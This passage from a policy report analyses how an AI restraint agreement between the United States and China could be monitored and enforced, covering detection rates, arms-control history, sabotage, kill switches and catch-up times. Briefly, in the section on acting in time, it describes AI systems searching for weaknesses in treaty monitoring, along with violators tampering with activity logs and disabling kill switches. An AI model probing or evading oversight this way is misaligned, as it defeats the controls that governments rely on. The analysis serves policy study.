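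But a smaller project can have a better chance of finishing undetected, even though it takes longer. Under the AI Futures Project's rule for compute and speed, a project with a third of the chips takes 2.2 times as long. If its detection rate also falls to a third, a five-year project with a 22% chance of finishing undetected becomes an 11-year project with a 34% chance. The honest state should therefore look for small, slow projects as well as the largest one its rival could build.

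The honest state also doesn't know the true detection rate. If it thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the average is still 0.3, but the chance that a project goes undetected for ten years is 19%, compared with 5% for a known rate of 0.3. This is because most of the projects that survive for long are well hidden. A project that has gone undetected for five years has an 88% chance of being one with the low rate. Several years without a detection are therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the simple formula implies.

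### False alarms

Most countries comply with most treaties most of the time, so even a good monitoring system's alarms will often be false. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a covert project. Its monitoring system raises an alarm in 80% of cases where there is a project and in 10% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a real project, and the system would raise 40 correct alarms. In the other 950, it would raise 95 false ones. After an alarm, the chance of cheating would therefore be only about 30% (40 out of 135).

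A second alarm from an independent, equally reliable source would raise the chance of cheating to 77%. This is a strong argument for several layers of monitoring, even when each is mediocre. A government that began with a higher suspicion, 20%, would reach 67% after a single alarm, which is one reason rivals and neutral countries can disagree in good faith about the same satellite image.

AI may make false alarms more common. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood agencies with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. False alarms can have terrible consequences. In 2002 American intelligence judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no active programme.

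### The record of secret weapons programmes

History offers a rough check on the detection rate. The table gives four programmes that governments hid while bound by treaties.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (expansion after the 1972 ban) | About 1973 | 1989 | 16 | The defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes |
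| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in the Gulf War, followed by a defector and intrusive inspections |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2001 | 2002 | 1–2 | A public announcement by an Iranian opposition group |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside the building, obtained by Israeli intelligence |

Insiders or internal documents were important in every case. Satellites and aircraft helped, but outsiders often didn't understand what they were looking at. Iraq had enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and American aircraft bombed one of the main plants in 1991 without knowing its purpose.

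Four exposures in about 32 years of hiding give a rate of roughly 0.12 a year, less than half the 0.3 in the example. At that rate, a covert project would have a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years. The start dates are debatable. Iran began centrifuge work in 1985, long before it broke ground at Natanz, and counting from 1985 lowers the rate to 0.08.

Even these rates may be too high, because they leave out programmes that were never discovered. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments had suspected the programme for years, but President F. W. de Klerk confirmed it only in 1993. If he had not announced it, they might still have only a suspicion.

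The number of people in a secret project is weak evidence that it will leak unless we also know how much they understand and how freely they can talk. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each had had a one-in-5,000 chance of exposing it each year, it would have stayed secret for only a few months. But most of the staff knew only their own part of the work and could not easily leave the country. MIRI may well still be right that a sprawling AI project would leak.

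Democracies can keep large secrets too, at least for a while. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed out of the news until August 1945, but Soviet spies were reporting from inside it well before then. The spying is the more relevant precedent for a Chinese government worried about American cheating, because that government would need a source in the right laboratory more than a leak to the newspapers. The United States may find spying in China harder, since the authorities there reportedly broke up much of the CIA's network of informants between 2010 and 2012.

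Cheating on an AI agreement would in some ways be easier to detect than in these cases, because hidden chips need far more electricity than a biological laboratory and none of the four governments had accepted anything like six layers of monitoring. A detection rate near 0.1 is a sensible starting point if rivals rely mainly on spying and luck. A rate of 0.3 or more is possible, but only if the new layers work.

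### How much doubt is acceptable

No monitoring system can rule out successful cheating, so governments have to decide how much risk to accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this choice when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell small ones from earthquakes, so the Western side wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 it asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but Nikita Khrushchev, who regarded inspections as a cover for spying, would not go above three.

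Suppose, for illustration, that there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random, 20 inspections would have an 82% chance of reaching at least one test, seven would have a 42% chance, and three would have a 20% chance. During the talks, seismologists improved these odds by ruling out more earthquakes. But they couldn't say whether a 42% chance of being caught would deter Moscow, or whether the military value of a few small tests justified insisting on more inspections.

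That depended on politics, because John F. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted any deal, and Khrushchev had to answer to a military that guarded its secrets. Negotiators never closed the gap of four inspections a year. In August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where violations were easy to detect, and left underground tests legal. Both superpowers kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century.

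A government that demanded near-certainty from an AI agreement could end up with no limits on the activity that worried it most. One that settled for weak monitoring to get a deal would accept a higher chance of being cheated. Analysts can use the detection model to estimate how much a given number of inspections or sensors reduces that chance, but governments have to decide what chance is acceptable.

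### Hidden research

Detection time is easier to estimate for chips than for the research that MIRI's draft prohibits, which can leave very little trace. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

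Many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, so a group with a promising method would eventually need a lot of compute, either hidden or declared. Larger experiments are also easier to find. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of every substantial training run on monitored chips for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This would keep new methods off the declared chips, which far outnumber the hidden ones, but a state could still use them in a secret data centre.

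The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small. Scher puts it at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview the most important ones. Scher guesses informally that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. The remaining researchers would be the most determined and probably the most careful, so they would be harder to find than the average researcher today.

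Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need hardly any human experts, because a government could copy its AI researchers instead of hiring people. Fewer people could then defect. Scher expects secret data centres to be the hardest problem at that point, because compute would be the only thing a violator still needed. The detection rate would therefore probably fall just as the project sped up, whereas the simple model holds it constant.

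### Plan A's confidence and its critics

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, planners are very confident by 2040 that no covert projects exist, thanks to better lie detectors and systems that verify AI work without exposing private data. Even without those tools, they think the other side would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100e, though they are less sure.

Lie detectors are a weak basis for estimating how long cheating would go undetected. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but, as Scher points out, scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. A better device may be developed, perhaps with AI's help, but the estimate should not assume one until it exists.

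Other critics worry less about the instruments than about the people who read them. Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI, points out that somebody has to decide whether an odd compute reading is an accounting error or a sign of a secret programme. In the plan's own accounts of how it might fail, the monitoring works and officials explain the results away. The Sverdlovsk dispute supports this concern, because it shows how long a convenient explanation can last. But Algorism's remedy, a code of conduct for decision-makers, seems unlikely to make much difference under pressure.

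One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan was less worried about covert projects than the planners were, and put the chance that spies would uncover one at more than 70%. If that means 70% within ten years, it implies a detection rate of 0.12 a year, the same as the historical rate.

The planners give the covert project less than a 10% chance of winning. If a project that finished undetected always won, a detection rate of 0.18 a year would keep its chances below 10% if it needed 13 years. That rate is only moderately higher than what rivals have achieved in the past. If the project's algorithms improved threefold a year and it needed four and a half years, the rate would have to be 0.51 a year, about four times the past rate.

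## Stopping a violator after discovery

Detection deters cheating only if the potential violator thinks the response will take away what it would gain by cheating. In January 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union were disputing how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in his article "After Detection—What?" that good inspectors would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

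### Why governments hesitate

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes Iklé's two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures recreate the balance that existed before the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because a cheater gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In AI, restoration would mean racing to catch up.

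Suppose a government considering a violation thinks its rival has an 80% chance of detecting it, and a 50% chance of responding effectively if it does. The government then expects a 40% chance of punishment. If punishment also removes its gain from the violation, it still gains on average by cheating unless the penalty is more than 1.5 times as large as that gain. Perfect detection would lower that figure to 1, while guaranteeing an effective response to any detected violation would lower it to 0.25. In this example, the rival would deter more cheating by guaranteeing its response than by improving its inspections.

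In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé doubted that governments could promise such a response. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain and would impress cautious violators more than reckless ones. The injured government might also have other plans involving the violator, such as a trade deal, that it valued more than punishing something already done. Iklé called punishment a "double sacrifice" because the injured country would have to pay for more weapons and accept a greater risk of an arms race.

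A democracy also has to persuade its voters and allies. Roberts points out that by 2001 many American allies distrusted US evidence of cheating. The Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union was using toxic "yellow rain" in Asia, and the Clinton administration had bombed a Sudanese medicine factory without persuading critics that it made weapons. Roberts adds that allies may find it easier to argue about the evidence than to join the punishment, especially if the cheating does not threaten them.

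### Two slow responses

The INF Treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) describes how Russia got around the ban. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested its 9M729 missile to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile land-based missile with an illegal range.

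The United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The six-year delay may have occurred because analysts disagreed about the missile or because the early tests stayed within the legal range, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of violations. According to Coats, it also demanded details to find out how the Americans knew.

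Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, more than ten years after the first signs of a violation. Leaving was a restorative measure, since it freed the United States to build similar missiles but did not remove Russia's. NATO had already said it would not put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

North Korea's case lasted even longer. It accepted inspections in April 1992 and declared 90 grams of plutonium. By September the IAEA's inspectors had found discrepancies and asked to visit two undeclared sites, but North Korea refused. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), American officials considered diplomatic, economic and military responses in 1994 but thought none of them was both effective and acceptable. A war could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, and few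 allies supported even sanctions. That October the United States offered fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants. By the end of 2005, the United States, Japan and South Korea had spent about $2.4 billion on the arrangement, but neither reactor was built.

The freeze held for eight years, which was a benefit. But in October 2002 North Korea privately admitted to having a secret uranium enrichment programme, and in January 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China blocked the UN Security Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal. The Council imposed its first sanctions in July 2006, after North Korea launched several missiles. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test three months later.

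| | Russia (INF Treaty) | North Korea (Non-Proliferation Treaty) |
|---|---|---|
| First signs of a violation | 2008 | September 1992 |
| Public challenge | July 2014 | February 1993 |
| Violator deploys or tests the weapon | December 2016 | October 2006 |
| Main penalty | August 2019 (US withdrawal) | July 2006 (first UN sanctions) |
| From challenge to penalty | 5 years | 13 years |

Koch and colleagues compared North Korea with three older cases: German rearmament after the First World War, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Iraq's weapons programmes. Only the radar dispute ended in peaceful compliance, after the United States insisted for six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. In the other three cases, the violator usually cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Koch and colleagues chose these cases because someone had cheated, so the cases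 are not a fair sample of arms control.

An agreement between the United States and China would have some advantages. Koch and colleagues find that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce, and a government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's AI would care far more about stopping the violation than Britain cared about German rifles. But in the older cases the threat of military action often persuaded violators to stop, and that threat is much less credible between two nuclear powers.

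Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify the most likely violations before signing a treaty and decide how they would respond to each. The treaty itself could specify the penalty, as the Iran deal did with its "snap-back" of UN sanctions. That would shorten the response lag because officials would not have to start negotiating a penalty after the cheating was discovered.

### The options for an AI violation

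A government that discovered a forbidden AI project would have four main options. The speeds and risks in this table are rough judgements.

| Response | Time to take effect | Effect on the project | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Days to publish, possibly years to work | Political pressure only | Low |
| Sanctions and chip denial | Months to years | Fewer new and replacement chips | Low to moderate |
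| Sabotage | Hours if prepared, months if not | Ruined or delayed training runs | Moderate |
| Attack on facilities | Hours to days after the order | Destroyed chips, though copies of the models may survive | High |

Exposing a violator is quick and takes few resources, but it may help the violator hide the rest of its programme by showing how investigators found the violation. Exposure could also slow a covert project that depends on methods published by legal labs, because those labs could then stop publishing. Under Plan A, however, governments also use these publications to monitor the legal labs, so stopping publication would weaken one kind of monitoring.

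Sanctions have a mixed record. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they were instrumental in North Korea's decisions in 1994, whereas Koch and colleagues think economic action would have had little practical effect. A narrower measure in 2005 clearly hurt North Korea. The United States froze about $25 million of North Korean money in a Macao bank, and North Korea refused to carry out a new disarmament agreement until it got the money back. The United States returned it in 2007, eight months after the nuclear test, but North Korea still did not fully comply.

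Denying a violator new chips does little to slow work on the chips it already has. Even if a fifth of a hidden stock failed each year and none were replaced, the project would still run at about 73% of its original pace after two years, under the AI Futures Project's rule relating compute to speed. Chip denial would also work better against China than against the United States, because America and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which many industries need, but American data centres could keep running for a long time on the chips they had.

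Sabotage could work faster. An attacker might corrupt the training data, cut the power or plant software that makes the chips produce subtle errors. A large training run gives an attacker many opportunities because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. A developer that saves regular copies of its model could recover from many kinds of sabotage even faster.

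An attack does the most damage, but the attacker needs to know where the chips are. Israel could destroy Syria's reactor in 2007 because it was a single building with a known location. If China spread 500,000 H100e across 100 sites of 5,000 each, destroying 90 of the sites would make the project about five times slower but would not end it. Bombing the hypothetical project that Plan A places beneath a hydroelectric station could also breach the dam and drown people downstream.

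### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development even without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals have reason to stop it, because it might succeed or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They would sabotage the project first, perhaps starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of how states are likely to behave, and do not advocate attacks.

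This kind of deterrence needs clear red lines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that rivals must be able to monitor a red line, communicate it clearly and tie it to something they want to prevent. One such red line could be training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. But a rival may not be able to measure that ability until training is nearly over, and the developer may not know in advance what the model will be able to do.

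The threat must also be credible, because a state that thought its rival was bluffing would carry on violating the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* questions whether governments would develop sabotage tools quickly enough, and whether leaders would use them, since most past sabotage happened in wartime and destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

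*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that both sides would also have to believe that going ahead carried a substantial risk of sabotage or war. Even then, the arrangement would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let smaller, better-hidden projects reach the same capability. If the underlying threat remains, the two states may eventually fight over it. The paper adds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war, so this danger alone does not make racing the better choice.

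A restraint agreement would fix some of these weaknesses by putting the red lines in writing, giving each side inspectors, and locating most of the chips. Plan A also deliberately makes the chips easy to destroy.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project would let each side destroy the other's new data centres to guard against a faster race after the deal collapses, an approach it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" (MACD). Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a version of MAIM.

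The plan has two ways of stopping a violator. One is a kill switch. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If one side withheld its messages, the other's chips would stop. The other way is to put each side's data centres within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada.

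Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a kill switch kills no one but someone might find a way to bypass it, while a data centre in a neighbouring country is a cruder safeguard that is much harder to fake. He said that if China had to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia, a world war could easily follow. If it moved to seize American data centres in Mongolia instead, their staff would probably destroy the chips to keep them out of Chinese hands, and fewer people would die. Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host such targets, but Kokotajlo thinks other countries would accept in return for money, a share of the compute, or the power that comes from having it on their soil.

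Each country would keep a "cold storage" reserve, out of reach of the destruction, with about as much compute as it had before the deal. The aim is to return both sides to where they started. Destroying only chips would not be enough, because a violator that kept its chip factories could quickly rebuild, and one that kept its automated industry could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts the factories and automated industry within the rival's reach too. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

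### Acting in time

In Forethought's critique, Davidson raises three objections to MACD. The first is that the other side might detect the violation too late, since a delay of several days could be fatal in an open breakout. Even if the explosion were unfinished, the violator could keep copying its best models and methods to safe places, then use them to rebuild first. It might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for such weaknesses, but admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring would also need to study them.

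Kokotajlo would use Plan A's research transparency to detect violations sooner. If auditors visited once a month, a company would have a month to misbehave between visits. Under Plan A, each research data centre would publish logs of its activity in real time, and rival companies and foreign governments could read them. That should minimise the delay in detection as long as the logs are accurate. Davidson worries that a violator might tamper with the system that produces the logs, and more readers would not help with that.

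Davidson also doubts that a rival could destroy a violator's compute quickly enough. The violator could prepare by secretly disabling the kill switches, disrupting the rival's forces and flying in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country from having a military presence near its data centres abroad or near the country hosting them.

The problem gets harder when more than two powers can start an explosion. Suppose Europe catches up. Some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute on its own. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might be Europe's partner in the violation.

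### Choosing to destroy

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the violator's compute would decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. With MACD, the honest state has to strike first. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. The same fear of retaliation could keep China from enforcing the agreement.

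Enforcing the agreement could also worsen China's position. In Davidson's figures, the American advantage in active compute shrinks to roughly 2 to 1 by 2040, but the chips in cold storage keep the pre-deal ratio of 10 to 1. If both sides destroyed everything within reach, leaving only the chips in storage, China would go from about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The United States, as the violator, would probably have saved its new models as well, so China would have destroyed much of its own economy and still be further behind.

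If China cheats instead, destroying the data centres would raise the American advantage from 2:1 to 10:1. An American threat to destroy the data centres is therefore more believable than a Chinese one, and the United States has less reason to fear the consequences of cheating. Chinese negotiators could ask for a smaller American reserve, but the United States might then see less point in the arrangement.

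The ratio may overstate China's loss because it leaves out time. If the United States started an explosion with all its 2040 compute, it could finish in about a day, and China would have almost no chance of catching up. If the United States had only the compute in cold storage, it would again need a year, ignoring any improvement in algorithms. China would still be behind, but it would have months to negotiate, sabotage the American project or find allies. A government that feared losing control of AI more than losing to its rival would value those months even more.

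Kokotajlo agrees that destroying compute would be enormously expensive, and told 80,000 Hours that it should be. If it were cheap, governments might do it over a tariff. The cost makes it a last resort against something worse, such as a rival on the verge of taking over the world. Governments would respond to less frightening behaviour with tariffs and other ordinary diplomatic pressure. Some critics object that governments could still use the threat in other disputes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction during an unrelated conflict.

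Kokotajlo also concedes that governments might be "too chicken" to act. In one possible case, a new American president believes safety research has succeeded, and companies announce they will build superintelligence. Other governments have doubts but think the project will probably turn out well, so they do not wreck their economies to prevent it. Kokotajlo considers this dangerous but better than today's race, because people would have had several years to study the technology. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but it means governments might never impose the main penalty, which matters to a state estimating what it would lose if its rival cheated.

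A state would have good reason to hesitate. The case for destruction depends on leaders believing that a fast explosion could be catastrophic, and Davidson points out that presidents and public opinion will change. Companies would also lobby hard against it. Nvidia has already campaigned successfully against export controls on its chips, and the owners of an automated economy would have far more to lose.

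If a kill switch merely stopped chips when "continue" messages were withheld, a government could halt its rival's data centres for a few days while it investigated, then let them restart. Leaders would find that much easier to order than permanent destruction. But they might also be tempted to use it to win a trade dispute, and the rival would probably stop their chips in return. A pause would work only on chips whose kill switches the violator had not disabled.

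### Letting machines decide

Davidson suggests that, as the overhang of compute grows, governments could get around human hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. A rival that knew the response was automatic could not hope that indecision or lobbying would prevent it. In Iklé's terms, the chance of an effective response would rise towards certainty.

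The obvious danger of an automatic system is a false alarm. If it had a one-in-10,000 chance each day of mistaking permitted work for a violation, it would have about a 31% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 360,000 per day. Designers could not easily test whether a system met that standard, because real violations would be rare and new ones might not resemble earlier ones.

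People have stopped disasters of this kind. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the warning was false; reflected sunlight had triggered it. An automatic system would have no person to make that judgment. It would also be a target for hackers, including those of a third country that wanted both powers to lose their compute. And the machine making the decision would itself be an advanced AI system with access to weapons, which is at odds with the agreement's purpose of keeping AI under human control.

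Governments could let automated systems shut down the chips but leave the decision to bomb to people. A false alarm would then mean losing a few days' work instead of most of the economy. If a violator had disabled its kill switches, though, people would again have to decide in time whether to bomb.

### Months for a covert project, hours for an open breakout

How fast a government must act depends on how the violator cheats. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, so that a covert project with 500,000 H100e needs four and a half years to finish. If the other side finds it after 2.3 years, about 26 months remain. A response that took effect within six months would leave a warning margin of 20 months, enough for a second attempt if the first failed. If the response took five years, as it did with Russia's missile, the project would finish nearly three years before the response took effect.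 Slower algorithmic progress could stretch the project to 13 years, in which case even a five-year response would be in time.

A partial response also helps against a covert project. Destroying half its chips would slow it by almost 40% and give inspectors or saboteurs more time to find the rest. Governments could begin by exposing the project and imposing sanctions, and keep an attack in reserve.

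In an open breakout, leaders would have to act almost at once. In 2033, when the explosion might take two weeks, monitors could raise the alarm on the first day, leaders could spend three days deciding, and their forces could need two more to destroy the data centres. That would leave eight days, but another week of debate would use up nearly all of them. By 2040, with an explosion lasting perhaps 14 hours, leaders would have to confirm the violation, decide and act in less than a day. Exposure and sanctions would then be useless, and only a kill switch or a strike prepared in advance could work.

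A government that doubts it could act so quickly could instead limit the compute that builds up under the agreement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms. He still prefers the original, partly because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. More compute could also make it practical to use safer but less efficient kinds of AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another contributor to the plan, makes a similar case, but only if governments prepare for the deal's collapse before they build the compute. The data centres would be valuable from the day they opened, so a government that waited to install the kill switches would face stronger opposition every year.

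## Estimating how fast the cheated state could catch up

If countermeasures fail or come too late, the honest state has to race. How much it loses depends on how far ahead the cheater is when the cheating is discovered, and on whether that lead then shrinks or grows.

### When a follower catches up

A follower closes a gap only while it advances faster than the leader. If both move at steady speeds, the time it needs is:

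catch-up time = lead at discovery / (follower's speed relative to the leader's − 1)

The lead is the number of months the leader took to build it. A follower that merely matches the leader's speed never catches up.

Recent progress has been steady enough for the formula to be useful. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. Suppose a cheater advances at that rate and is eight months ahead, or about nine points, when the other side finds out. The table shows how long the honest state would need to catch up with different amounts of compute. The middle column uses the AI Futures Project's rule for how compute affects the speed of research, and the last column uses Gan's weaker rule.

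| Honest state's compute relative to the cheater's | Catch-up time, strong effect of compute | Catch-up time, weak effect of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Never | Never |
| 2 times | 13 months | 19 months |
| 4 times | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 2 months | 4 months |

These times assume that the honest state restarts on the day of discovery. If it spends three months redirecting chips and reassembling teams, the cheater's lead grows to 11 months. With twice the cheater's compute, the honest state would need about 21 months from discovery to catch up, instead of 13.

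An accelerating leader is much harder to catch. Suppose a cheater follows Gan's path from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI, covering the first half of the distance in 15 months and the second half in three. The other side, which has stayed at the Automated Coder, discovers the violation after 15 months and has enough compute to move twice as fast.

The cheater finishes the second half of the distance in three months because its better models are now speeding up its research. The honest state has to cover the whole distance. Its research also speeds up as its own models improve, but it needs nine months, so it finishes six months after the cheater. Without these speedups, both would finish in 15 months. To finish at the same time as the cheater, the honest state would have to move six times as fast as the cheater did, which would take 13 times the cheater's compute under the strong rule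 and 36 times under the weak one.

Such large ratios are unlikely in an open breakout, where both states have big data centres, but they are normal for a covert project. Under the strong rule, a state with all of the world's research compute could repeat a year of work by Plan A's hypothetical project in nine days if it knew the project's methods. A state with a tenth as much would need six or seven weeks. The honest state can therefore recover from most covert cheating, unless it discovers the project just before the end.

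### What the cheated state restarts with

Under Plan A, the honest state would have data centres full of chips running permitted models. It could turn many of them to research within days by taking them away from paying customers. But it might soon lose them. Forethought points out that a violator could prepare to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival detected the secret project. The violator could also withhold the "continue" messages that the rival's chips need. In the worst case, the honest state would restart with only its cold-storage reserve.

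The cheated state would also have its last permitted models and every method that companies had published. Once the agreement had failed, it could adopt the banned methods too. The cheater's secret discoveries would be a more lasting advantage.

Researchers are harder to bring back than chips are to redirect. During a long shutdown they would change careers, retire or fall out of practice, while the cheater's team kept working. Some people want this loss of skill. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested that governments should destroy the chip factories and disperse the teams that run them. That would greatly slow an open breakout, but it would also leave the honest state with very little means of catching up if a covert project had kept its chips and experts.

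| | Agreement that lets compute grow, such as Plan A | Long shutdown that dismantles chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 100 times as much compute by 2033 | Few left, and a decade or more to rebuild |
| Models | Improve up to the ceiling | Stay at the last permitted level |
| Researchers | Keep working within the rules | Disperse and lose practice |
| Methods | Accumulate in public, including banned ones | Hardly improve, except in secret |

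*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a further reason to expect a slow restart after a shutdown. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people, grows in proportion to compute. A state that had stopped adding chips would therefore have to start adding them again before its algorithms improved at the old rate. The model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so it applies only to races without one.

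The honest state would also learn something from the discovery itself. Knowing that a goal is achievable saves a follower from many dead ends, even if the leader keeps the method secret. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, though its spies had also supplied much of the design. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but hid their full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scores slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on Epoch AI's index.

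### How far behind followers are today

The current race between American and Chinese companies provides the best evidence of how closely one state can follow another. Comparing models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has measured newer ones. It treats models like students taking an exam and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that:

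probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. To estimate a model's lag, CAISI finds the earlier American model with a similar ability and counts the months between the two releases. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks and judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave somewhat shorter lags for a model from another Chinese company.

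| Chinese model | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking skills (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. On one of these, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of school mathematics problems, they scored 96% and 99%.

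Gaps expressed as percentages can therefore be misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. These percentages measure differences in performance, which may be small because both countries' models are near the top of the scale. They do not measure how many months a government would need to catch up.

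The largest disagreement is over Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China's lag was no longer the usual estimate of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, found the model significantly below the frontier at hacking. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The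 American models achieved the most serious kind of attack in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

More recent news suggests a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. A planner could reasonably assume a gap of six to nine months in overall ability, while allowing for a much smaller or larger one in any single skill.

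### Months behind and months still to go

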